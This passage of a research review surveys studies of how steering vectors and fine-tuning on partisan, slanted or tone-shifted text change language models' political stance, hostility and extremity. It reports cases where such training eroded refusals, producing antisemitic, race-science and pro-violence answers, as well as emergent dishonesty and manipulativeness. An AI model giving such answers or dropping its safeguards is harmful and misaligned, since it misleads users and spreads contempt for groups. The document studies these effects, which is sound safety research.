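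Political stance may also be less uniform than sentiment. The researchers fitted 20 directions to tweets for or against several targets, such as feminism and Hillary Clinton, and tested them on a target they had left out. In the five models, the directions captured between 30% and 74% of the difference between supporters and opponents of the new target. When the researchers tested sentiment on a new type of review, the range was 43% to 96%, and each model did better on sentiment than on stance. This supports building a separate vector for each issue.

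Some traits may not correspond to a single direction. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that refusal is easy to steer because a model either refuses or complies, whereas hallucination is harder because it covers several different failures. One type of hallucination is a claim with no support in the prompt or the training data. Steering against it with two of the methods improved accuracy in Llama by roughly 50% over the unsteered model, but steering barely worked in Gemma or Qwen. Ong and colleagues could reliably steer only 52 of their 67 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

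These failures matter for tests of hostility, because a vector that hardly moves the stance can look safe.

### Whether politics and hostility come apart

Researchers can steer hostility too. For *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), they had a model respond with or without hostility to people from another group, in everyday places such as cafés and parks. They used the difference of means between the two conditions as a steering vector and tested it on new scenarios. Steering toward hostility raised the average hostility rating from 1.63 to 4.44. Steering away from it lowered the rating only to 1.40, probably because the model showed little hostility to begin with.

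There are vectors for politics and for hostility, but the political studies have done little to test how the two interact. There is weak evidence both that political views can be separated from hostility, from the modest overlap between politics and sentiment, and that some vectors mix them, from the changes in emotional charge that Tam describes in vectors made from politicians' tweets. The main problem is that hardly any studies have tested this directly, and neither of these results measures contempt for people.

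The missing experiment would not be expensive, since several of these studies used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could build one vector from calm arguments for and against lower immigration, and another from angry restrictionist posts and calm replies. After matching the two vectors' effects on stance, the researcher would score the model's outputs for hostility and extremity. The prompts should include insults from opponents as well as neutral questions, because the model may produce hostile text only when provoked.

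The hostility vector could also help test whether politeness training hides a link between the political stance and hostility, a question that prompting left open. The researcher would steer the model with the calm political vector and measure whether activations at later layers moved toward hostility. If they did while the answers stayed polite, that would suggest the model still links the stance to hostility but its training keeps the hostility out of the text. The researcher could then fine-tune the model on neutral text to see whether hostility appears in its answers.

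## Fine-tuning on text that partisans wrote

A model fine-tuned on partisan posts can learn to reproduce any hostility they contain. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) measured how much hostility carries over by training small models on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, then comparing how the models wrote about "us" and "them".

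### The "We are" and "They are" test

The test uses two ideas from social psychology, ingroup solidarity (favouring one's own group) and outgroup hostility (disliking other groups). The researchers have a model complete sentences that begin with "We are" or "They are". They collect 1,000 sentences of each type, leaving out very short or repetitive ones, and a classifier labels each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

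The score for outgroup hostility is a ratio of odds, where odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

outgroup hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative ÷ odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

Ingroup solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. A score of 1 means no difference between the groups. The researchers estimate both scores with a regression that adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

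They first ran the test on 77 models with no partisan training. In the 56 that could complete the bare opening words, outgroup sentences were 115% more likely to be negative and ingroup sentences were 93% more likely to be positive. For human-written sentences from four web corpora of the kind used in pretraining, the figures were 70% and 68%. So a model can write more warmly about "us" than about "them" without partisan training.

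Post-trained models mostly had smaller gaps. In the preprint that Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title, GPT-4 scored 1.00 for hostility and 1.04 for solidarity, which is essentially no gap. But most of these models needed a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, and this may explain some of the difference.

### What the tweets changed

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on partisans' tweets, making a Republican and a Democratic version of each. They trained each version on the tweets once, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the models' outgroup sentences were 550% more likely to be negative than their ingroup sentences, compared with 83% before. Ingroup sentences were 361% more likely to be positive than outgroup ones, compared with 86% before.

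"More likely" refers to odds here, which makes the changes sound larger than they are. A 550% increase means the odds are 6.5 times as high, but the probability is only about three times as high. The preprint's regression coefficients allow an estimate of the underlying percentages for sentences of average length and vocabulary.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "They are" sentences that are negative | 19% | 63% |
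| "We are" sentences that are negative | 11% | 21% |
| "They are" sentences that are positive | 32% | 16% |
| "We are" sentences that are positive | 46% | 47% |

Fine-tuning hardly made the models more positive about "us". The solidarity score rose because positive sentences about "them" became half as common. Hu and colleagues describe the models as roughly five times more hostile to outgroups, but the increase depends on the measure. The share of "They are" sentences that were negative roughly tripled, and the odds of one being negative rose about sevenfold.

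Some of this increase may not be hostility, because the classifier measures sentiment rather than contempt. The meaning of "they" probably also changed. On the web it can refer to anyone or anything, but in partisan tweets it must often mean the other party, and criticising the other party's conduct is a normal part of holding a political view. The published examples include both criticism and contempt. One sentence from a Republican model accuses "them" of blocking reconciliation, and another calls Democrats evil. A sentence from a Democratic model says its target is as despicable as Trump supporters.

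The experiment also lacks a control for Twitter itself. Hu and colleagues compared the partisan models with the same models before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much of the change would have come from training on tweets about football or television, some of which are also hostile.

Even with these reservations, a rise from 19% to 63% is hard to explain unless the models learned some hostility, and it happened with both parties' tweets. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the Republican tweets had the larger effect. That may be specific to these tweets, since which party's Reddit comments were more offensive changed within a few years.

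BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Before the partisan training, none of its four sizes showed statistically significant outgroup hostility, but all four became substantially more hostile after one pass through the tweets. So a post-trained model that starts without significant hostility can still become hostile quickly. But developers trained BLOOMZ to perform tasks, not specifically to be polite, so a modern assistant might take longer to become hostile.

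### Removing the hostile sentences

Hu and colleagues then asked which sentences were responsible. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, on seven versions of the data:

- the full set of tweets
- half of the positive ingroup sentences removed, half of the negative outgroup sentences removed, or half of both
- all of the positive ingroup sentences removed, all of the negative outgroup sentences removed, or all of both

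Removing half of either type lowered both biases only slightly. Removing all of either type lowered them further. Removing all of both types returned the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared.

The weak effect of removing half of the negative "they" sentences is a little surprising. Removing them halves the odds that a remaining "they" sentence is negative, whatever the starting share, so a model that simply copied the proportions in its data should have lost about half of its outgroup score. The drop may have been smaller because the model also learns its attitude to "them" from sentences the filter left alone. A developer who removes only the worst posts might likewise see little improvement.

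The filter picked out sentences containing a word such as "we" or "they", then scored them with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1 using a dictionary and some rules. Scores above 0.05 counted as positive and scores below −0.05 as negative. At such a low threshold, the filter would catch mild criticism along with abuse. It would also miss insults that name their target instead of using a pronoun, such as "Democrats are traitors".

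The success of the full removal is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers removed negative sentences about "them" and then tested the model by asking it for sentences about "them". They got similar results with other openings, such as "They believe" and "Their way is", but those openings use forms of the same pronoun. A model that had learned to express contempt for Democrats by name could have passed. A better test would ask the filtered models to write about the other party's politicians and voters, with no pronoun in the prompt.

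Hu and colleagues also did not measure whether the partisan stance survived. There is reason to expect some loss, because the filter would probably remove sentences that state a political position without insulting anyone, such as "We support secure borders" (positive about the ingroup) and "They would wreck the health service" (negative about the outgroup). But a tweet like "Medicare for All would save lives" would stay in the data because it has no pronoun.

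So the filtered model may express partisan views calmly, or it may no longer express them much at all. Testing this would take little work, because a way of questioning such models about politics already existed. The tweets came from CommunityLM, an earlier project that trained language models on them to study the worldviews of the two parties. Hu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that curating data raises questions about representing diverse viewpoints authentically.

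### Other partisan sources

Tweets are unusually angry, so it would help to know what happens with calmer sources. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports on models trained on news articles and Reddit posts. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used posts from Truth Social, whose audience is largely conservative, and from Democratic forums on Reddit. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) used magazines, books and answers written by a model.

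| Study | Partisan text | Models | Measured stance? | Measured hostility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Tweets | GPT-2, BLOOM, BLOOMZ | No | Indirectly, through sentiment |
| Feng and colleagues | News and Reddit, with hateful text removed | RoBERTa, GPT-2 | Yes | No |
| Agiza and colleagues | Truth Social and Reddit | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Yes | No |
| Rozado | Magazines, books and synthetic answers | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No |

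None of the four studies measured both stance and hostility, so they can't show how much hostility comes with a given change in stance, which a developer would need to know to choose between sources. Comparing one study's stance results with another's hostility results wouldn't work either, because the models, texts and training methods all differ.

### Partisan text without the hate

Feng and colleagues come closest to testing cleaned-up partisan text. They built six collections of similar size, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and from the same three kinds of Reddit forum. Before training, they used a hate-speech classifier to remove potentially hateful text, because they did not want to create hateful models.

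The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally moved toward the text's political leaning. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller and, given Kamal and colleagues' results with neutral text, may not reflect any learned politics.

Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people on social media argue more about cultural issues. Reddit's more personal and emotional tone could also be responsible, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training for longer on more data did not push the model to the extremes of the scale.

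Training can therefore change a model's stance even after at least some hateful text has been removed. But Feng and colleagues didn't check whether the trained models wrote hostile text, and they couldn't have done so with RoBERTa, which fills in missing words and doesn't write replies. The classifier may also have missed calmly expressed intolerance, as such classifiers often do.

They looked instead at how the partisan versions of RoBERTa classified other people's text. They trained each version further to detect hate speech, then tested it on posts that attacked different groups. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for some of the groups.

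| Group under attack | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues write that the right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting it against men and white people. The advantage was small for white people, and only the version trained on right-leaning news had an advantage for men. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score of all for men. Most of the gaps are only a point or two, so some may be noise.

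The same bias appeared when the models judged misinformation. Left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning versions did the reverse. Overall accuracy fell from 88.8% in the original model to 86.0% after fine-tuning on right-leaning Reddit and 87.8% after left-leaning Reddit. Left-leaning news made almost no difference, but right-leaning news reduced accuracy to 86.5%, so edited text was not always safer.

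These results suggest that removing hateful text doesn't stop a model from becoming partisan in its judgements. Civelli and colleagues found the same problem with persona prompts, but fine-tuning causes it in every task the model performs. Feng and colleagues found that combining the judgements of models with different leanings improved accuracy in hate-speech and misinformation detection, but this only helps a developer who doesn't want a partisan model.

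### Posts and prose compared

Agiza and colleagues also filtered their data, but for political content. They had Llama 3 70B score each post on how clearly it expressed the intended ideology, with the top score for strong, explicit expression. The scale does not penalise hostility, and the filter may even select for it, since angry posts often make clear which side the writer is on.

For each post that passed, the same model wrote an instruction to which the post could be the answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning question-and-answer examples, which moved the models further than the raw posts did. Agiza and colleagues tracked the change with the Political Compass Test and with GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers to a few questions, such as one asking for an opinion of Donald Trump. The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social and the left-leaning posts from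 Reddit, so any difference in tone between the trained models could be due to the platforms rather than the politics.

Their printed examples show such a difference. Asked about public education, the right-leaning Mistral model called it "a joke" that exists to indoctrinate children, while the left-leaning one called it a fundamental right. The first answer shows contempt for an institution rather than a group of people, and one pair of examples can't show what was typical. The left-leaning model also introduced itself as a libertarian who believed in the rule of law, so it had not learned its side's views very reliably.

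The models' style followed their training text even when their stance stayed the same. Agiza and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write the answers for a second dataset. A Llama model trained on posts opposed the death penalty in one short sentence without capital letters, while the version trained on those answers opposed it in formal prose and gave several reasons. This is only an illustration, but we would expect it if a model can learn the same position in different styles.

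Replacing posts with tidy prose can introduce other problems. The second dataset pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one, and training pushes the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. In one right-leaning pair, the speaker is asked how they make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies partly on think tanks that share the speaker's values, while the rejected one cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Training on such pairs could teach a model to be a less careful researcher, which isn't part of any conservative policy position. A toxicity score would not reveal this, because both answers are polite.

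Of the four studies, Rozado's used the calmest sources. Rozado fine-tuned LeftWingGPT on publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. Both training sets also included synthetic answers to political questions. Each set contained about 7 million tokens, in passages that averaged a little over 200 tokens, several times the length of a tweet and long enough for some argument.

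Both models moved in the intended direction on a set of eleven political orientation tests. Rozado also made a third model, DepolarizingGPT, from the writings of a think tank that tries to integrate the two sides' perspectives, and it ended up closer to the centre. These results are good evidence that edited prose, combined with synthetic answers, can change a model's stance in either direction, but they don't show whether the prose or the synthetic answers caused the change.

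Rozado didn't score the models for hostility or extremity, so we can only guess that RightWingGPT writes more like Scruton than like an angry online poster. I think the guess is reasonable because the style of Agiza and colleagues' models closely followed their training text. To check it, someone would only need to ask both models the same questions, including some rude ones, and score the answers.

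### Whether newer models would do the same

All of these models are old or small by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned had 3 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 was a capable assistant when Rozado used it, but newer models have long since replaced it. The findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how much hostility a current model would pick up.

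Newer base models still show the gap between "us" and "them". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* found it as large in Llama 3 8B as in GPT-2 Large. Hu and colleagues had also found that outgroup hostility rose very slightly with model size across 13 model families, so there is little reason to expect greater size alone to remove the problem.

The 2026 study also compared the 300 internal connections that mattered most for positive text about "us" with the 300 that mattered most for negative text about "them". The two sets shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama 3 8B. If negativity about "them" is more separate from positivity about "us" in newer models, a developer might only need to remove the negative sentences about the outgroup and could keep statements such as "We support secure borders". This is speculative, because the researchers did not train any model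 on partisan text and they warn against reading their four models as a trend.

Current assistants start out much more polite than GPT-2, but their politeness depends partly on the text in their context. In real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, Hu and colleagues found that the models' outgroup sentences were 57% more likely to be negative than their ingroup sentences. The gap was even larger in the users' own sentences, which may have influenced the models' replies. If the 30 tweets in Nudo and colleagues' prompts could make some models ruder, thousands of tweets in a fine-tuning set could plausibly have a stronger effect that lasts at least until the model is trained to be polite again.

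## Fine-tuning on calm text with a political slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on dry economics answers with a political slant. The models changed their views on topics far from economics, and some gave extreme answers unlike anything in the training text. The experiment came close to testing the speaker-inference account, which predicts that calm, well-sourced examples should help keep extremism out.

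### Two hundred economics questions

Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical questions. Its instructions described two schools of economics and banned mention of political parties, politicians and culture-war topics, as well as moralistic language. For example, the right-leaning answer to a question about what to tax is consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer is capital income and wealth, on the grounds that the rich have most of both. Both answers could appear in an economics textbook. The researchers read every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

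They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then did the same with several other kinds of text.

| Models | Training examples | What the answers are like |
|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right, Econ-Left, Econ-Balanced | 200 each | Academic prose about economics |
| The same three, "Assistant" | 200 each | The same arguments in the usual chatbot tone |
| The same three, "Applied" | 62 each | Practical business and finance advice |
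| HR-DEI-Focus | 50 | Workplace advice that stresses structural causes and inclusion |
| Music-Right, Music-Left | 100 each | Short personal answers that prefer country music, or pop, indie and hip-hop |
| Food-Scientist, Food-Scientish, Food-Pseudo | 100 each | Food-safety advice that is scientific, accurate but in a wellness-magazine tone, or false |
| ThinkTank-Right, ThinkTank-Left | 147 and 92 | Explainer pages that think tanks published |

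The balanced models make this design stronger than that of the experiments with partisan tweets, which had no comparison model trained on similar text without the slant.

### How far the slant spread

Graham and colleagues call the reach of a shift its breadth. A judge model rates the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and for each topic the researchers compute

shift = average lean after fine-tuning − average lean before

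A topic counts toward breadth if its shift is distinguishable from zero. The ten main topics included criminal justice, the environment, health and cultural taste, none of which appeared in the economics answers.

Econ-Right moved right on all ten and Econ-Left moved left on all ten, each by 0.20 on average. Both also shifted on everyday subjects such as food and shopping, though usually by less. Their answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Econ-Balanced moved right by only 0.05, so most of the change came from the slant.

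Judges from three other model families agreed almost perfectly on which topics moved and in which direction, but disagreed on which side moved more. The shift was larger in Econ-Right by Claude Sonnet 5's scores and larger in Econ-Left by GPT-4o's, so these results can't show that either side spreads further.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports similar spillover from training on liberal and conservative conversations. The effect faded as the questions moved away from politics, but still changed the model's results on a test of gender bias. Training on documents that presented facts about subjects such as factory farming changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions, but not its answers to more distant ones. A developer might therefore get less spillover by teaching a model the facts behind a view than by training it on text in which people state the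 view.

Training a model on one political topic may change its opinions on others because its stances on many topics depend on some of the same neurons. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* trains left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model on a single topic and looks for the neurons whose activity differs most between them. It distinguishes general political neurons, which influence the model's stance on every topic, from neurons that influence its stance on only one. If so, training on economics would change the model's opinions about prisons to the extent that it altered the general neurons.

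### Whether an assistant's tone contains the spread

The "Assistant" versions kept the arguments and the slant of the economics answers but dropped the academic prose. This reduced the spillover measured in the models' free writing, with the average shift falling from 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-leaning model and from 0.20 to 0.16 for the left-leaning one. The rightward shift fell from 0.32 to 0.11 on criminal justice but hardly changed on the environment and education.

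Multiple-choice tests give a different picture.

| Model | Shift in free writing | Share of left-leaning choices on 159 questions | Political Compass, economic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0 | 70% | −8.38 |
| Econ-Balanced | −0.05 | 59% | −3.50 |
| Econ-Right | −0.20 | 42% | −4.00 |
| Econ-Right-Assistant | −0.13 | 33% | +1.38 |
| Econ-Left | +0.20 | 86% | −10.00 |
| Econ-Left-Assistant | +0.16 | 83% | −8.75 |

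When the models had to pick a side, Econ-Right-Assistant was further right than Econ-Right. An assistant's tone may make a right-wing shift less visible in the model's writing without making it smaller. The judge scores implicit signals such as framing and emphasis, and a conversational answer might contain fewer of them than an economist's. A developer who relied on the free-writing score alone could conclude that the tone had limited the shift.

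The last column also gives reason for caution about the Political Compass Test. Fine-tuning on balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly further right than fine-tuning on right-leaning ones did, which fits the earlier finding that neutral text can shift scores on this test as much as political text can.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues wrote two sets of 85 prompts to draw out extreme views. One covers subjects such as race science, antisemitism and white nationalism, and the other covers revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. A judge model scored how extreme each answer was, from 0 to 1.

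| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Econ-Balanced-Assistant | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Econ-Right-Assistant | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Econ-Left-Assistant | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| HR-DEI-Focus | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 |

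Some of the answers behind these averages are extreme. Econ-Right-Assistant attributed most of an IQ gap between racial groups to genes. When the user asked for the best case for violent revolution, Econ-Left argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Because the user requested a one-sided argument, this second answer is weaker evidence of what the model would say without such a request.

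The averages are harder to interpret because the judge rates how well the model resisted extreme content, and the researchers then reverse that rating to get an extremity score. A neutral or evasive answer, or an unexplained refusal, scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 normally objects strongly, so a model that only stopped objecting would score far higher without endorsing anything. The researchers write on their workshop poster that one model produces extreme outputs "28% of the time". If that refers to Econ-Right's average score of 0.28, they are treating an average as a frequency.

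The training seems to have loosened the model's safeguards rather than simply importing the right-wing fringe. Econ-Right's score rose by 0.19 on the right-wing test and by 0.20 on the left-wing one, and a shift to the right alone would not explain greater leniency toward communist atrocities. Econ-Balanced, which had no slant, matched Econ-Right on the right-wing test. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that this happens because the training disrupts the mechanism that routes such requests to a refusal.

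Econ-Right and Econ-Left were firmer than the original model, however, when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. On 40 such prompts, both scored 0.82 out of 1 for pushing back, against 0.74 for the original. The academic manner may explain both changes, since a professor would correct a patient's mistake but treat a repugnant theory as a subject for analysis. The result for Econ-Right-Assistant fits this explanation, as it scored close to the original model on the left-wing test.

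The slant still seems to have caused a modest increase in extremity on both sides that balanced economics text doesn't explain. When the researchers reran the right-wing test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. So 0.15 of the 0.26 increase also appeared with balanced text, and the slant can account for the other 0.11. By the same comparison, the slant added 0.15 to Econ-Left's score on the left-wing test in the table.

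### Text that reveals more about the speaker

Music-Right became the most extreme of the political models after fine-tuning on 100 short answers about music. When a user asked what it thought of Jewish people, it repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish power. On a German voting guide, the original GPT-4.1's answers most closely matched the positions of the Greens, while Music-Right's most closely matched those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

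This result is strange if models learn only the content of their examples, but less so if they infer what kind of person is speaking. The researchers chose the answers to suggest a conservative, American, working-class person, and six judge models that saw the answers without labels usually identified the intended side. The economics answers give impersonal arguments, while the music answers give one person's likes and dislikes. The stereotype may also have been cruder than any real country music fan. The experiment had no neutral music model, so it can't separate the effect of the stereotype from that of training GPT-4.1 to give blunt personal opinions.

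The shift in HR-DEI-Focus was more one-sided. Its left-wing score tripled, and its right-wing score fell slightly. In one answer it endorsed disruptive direct action against fascist organisers. Its average shift on unrelated topics was 90% as large as Econ-Left's, although it was fine-tuned on only 50 examples of workplace advice.

Human-written text produced the effect too. ThinkTank-Right, trained on pages from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, moved right by only 0.07 on average. ThinkTank-Left, trained on pages from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress, moved left by 0.11. Yet the share of answers to the extreme-views prompts that scored at least 0.7 for extremity rose from 0.4% to 24.7% in ThinkTank-Right and to 5.1% in ThinkTank-Left. Neutral answers score about 0.5, so they can't explain those increases.

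The gap between the two think-tank models is weak evidence that right-leaning sources are riskier, because the collections differed in size and subject and the researchers trained each model only once. But the result does show that a model whose stance shifts modestly can still give many extreme answers, so a developer can't infer how extreme a model is from how far its politics moved.

### Prompting with the same examples

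Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in a system prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting, and told the unmodified GPT-4.1 to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On new economics questions, prompting with examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. It moved the answers right by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for Econ-Right, and left by 0.17, compared with 0.24 for Econ-Left. On the ten other topics, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the average by only −0.01, while fine-tuning on such examples moved it by −0.20. Left-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by 0.15, about three-quarters as far as fine-tuning did.

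The right-leaning prompt therefore seems to have changed only the answers about economics, as a developer would want. However, the lack of change on other topics may be two shifts cancelling out. Five snobbish answers about classical music, which have no obvious politics, moved the model left by about 0.11. If any set of examples tends to push GPT-4.1 left, that push would hide spillover from right-leaning examples and exaggerate it for left-leaning ones. A prompt with five balanced economics answers would test this.

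Prompting also produced less extreme answers than fine-tuning did, according to the poster. A developer can use a few-shot prompt to preview, with little compute, which way a dataset will push a model, but training may be unsafe even if the preview shows no problems.

### A smaller model and a diluted dataset

The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. On average, Econ-Left moved left by 0.09 and Econ-Right moved right by 0.04. Econ-Right's shift was less than Econ-Balanced's 0.06, so the free-writing score provides no evidence that the right-leaning slant itself spread. The forced-choice test does provide some, since the share of left-leaning answers fell by 18 percentage points for Econ-Right and 6.5 for Econ-Balanced. The researchers trained Gemma by a different method, so model size may not explain the smaller effect.

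The researchers also tried mixing 200 ordinary assistant examples, such as coding help and how-to questions, with the 200 slanted ones. For Econ-Right, the average shift on other topics fell from 0.20 to 0.02, and only two of the ten topics still moved detectably. For Econ-Left, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and all ten still moved. They suggest that dilution works better when the slant opposes the model's existing lean.

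Mixing lowered Econ-Right's extremity from 0.40 to 0.22 on the rerun of the right-wing test, where the original model scored 0.14. The paper describes extremity on the left side as essentially unchanged, but it bases this on Econ-Left's score on the right-wing test, which was already low. The researchers never gave the mixed models the left-wing test, so nobody knows whether mixing makes a left-leaning model less extreme.

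Dilution is easy to do and looks promising for right-leaning data. Recommending it would also require knowing how much of the intended stance on economics remains. If the stance weakened as much as the spillover, the developer could have got the same result by training less.

### Changing only the tone

Comparing the two food-safety models tests whether tone alone can change a model's answers. Food-Scientist and Food-Scientish learned from answers with the same facts, but Food-Scientish's training answers used the voice of a wellness magazine and framed food in terms of purity and contamination. Both sets included, for instance, the fact that bacteria multiply quickly between 40°F and 140°F.

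Food-Scientish became more credulous on all the topics tested. On a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous), its score rose by 0.48 on health, 0.24 on science and 0.53 on architecture. The judge considers how "wellness-coded" the language is, so the score partly measures tone and would rise even if the model's advice stayed sound.

The delusion prompts are a better test because they measure whether the model corrects the user. Food-Scientish's pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while Food-Scientist's rose to 0.82. The score for Food-Pseudo, which was trained on false answers, fell to 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, Food-Scientish's reply was sympathetic but left out the correction that the original model had given.

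The wellness answers were accurate and calm, but training on their friendly, intuitive voice made the model less willing to correct dangerous beliefs. By analogy, a developer could collect accurate, calm arguments for a political view and still teach the model bad habits through the way they are written.

A test of general ability would not have revealed the problem. Food-Scientish's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's, and every other model except Food-Pseudo stayed within one point.

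### When both sides move the same way

The music results suggest that a model can infer a whole political identity from small cultural cues. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, looked for a similar effect and didn't find it. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

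The models rated their support for nine things, including abortion, gay marriage and the Republican Party, from 0 to 9. Their ratings often differed considerably from the original model's, but usually in similar ways. Both gave higher ratings than the original to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, where the original model gave it a 5.

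Terry suggests two explanations. The original model normally denies having personal opinions, so the training may simply have taught both copies to express some. The answers may also be noise from models that had become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, some replies contradicted the rating or made no sense.

Team names alone also reveal less about a speaker than the music answers do. A Southern team has many liberal fans, while Music-Right's examples combined a taste for country with disdain for hip-hop and "filthy" lyrics. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so Terry's result doesn't refute the music result.

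Support for gun rights increased in both the Southern and coastal models, which shows why a study needs to train a model on each side. Anyone who had trained only the Southern model could have taken the increase as a sign that it had absorbed Southern conservatism, but the coastal model's increase rules that out. Similarly, Econ-Right's higher score on the left-wing test suggests that the politics of a right-trained model's examples may not explain every change in the model.

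### Whether disbelief is the cause

Another possible explanation for the extreme answers is that training a model to give answers it takes to be false can make it behave badly, whatever the politics of those answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on answers about harmless subjects (maths, trivia, cooking and sports), sorted into five levels of wrongness. They then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal emergent misalignment.

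The more implausible the answers were to the original model, the worse the trained model behaved. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The trained models wrote wrong answers but still favoured the true ones when choosing between options. The researchers suspect this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

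How the training data presented a false claim also affected misalignment. The researchers picked 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already believed, and wrote two kinds of training data for a false outcome. One kind came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome, and the other from a model with a coherent account of a world in which it had happened. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, so screening for harmful text would not have revealed the difference.

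This could matter for politics if models represent one side's views as less true. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a link of that kind in reward models, which developers use to score text when training other models to produce higher-scoring text. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average for 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset.

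The cause of the lean remains unknown. The researchers had removed overtly political examples from the training data, and differences in writing style didn't explain most of the lean. Assistants trained to be helpful and harmless also lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that find a mild to strong left lean in leading models.

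A developer who trains a model to argue for a right-leaning view might therefore be unknowingly training it against its own beliefs. But disbelief doesn't explain the economics results well. Fulay and colleagues found that the lean varied by topic, and that the reward models preferred right-leaning statements about taxes. If GPT-4.1 is similar, it should find Econ-Right's answers about taxation fairly plausible. Disbelief also can't easily explain why Econ-Left became more extreme, or why Econ-Balanced did after training on textbook answers. Nor does it apply to a taste for country music, which isn't a claim that a model could disbelieve.

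Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also saw a different kind of change, with models drifting toward dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness, whereas the economics models moved in opposite political directions depending on their slant. Disbelief is a more likely explanation for Food-Pseudo's behaviour, since its training answers were false and it behaved much worse than any other model.

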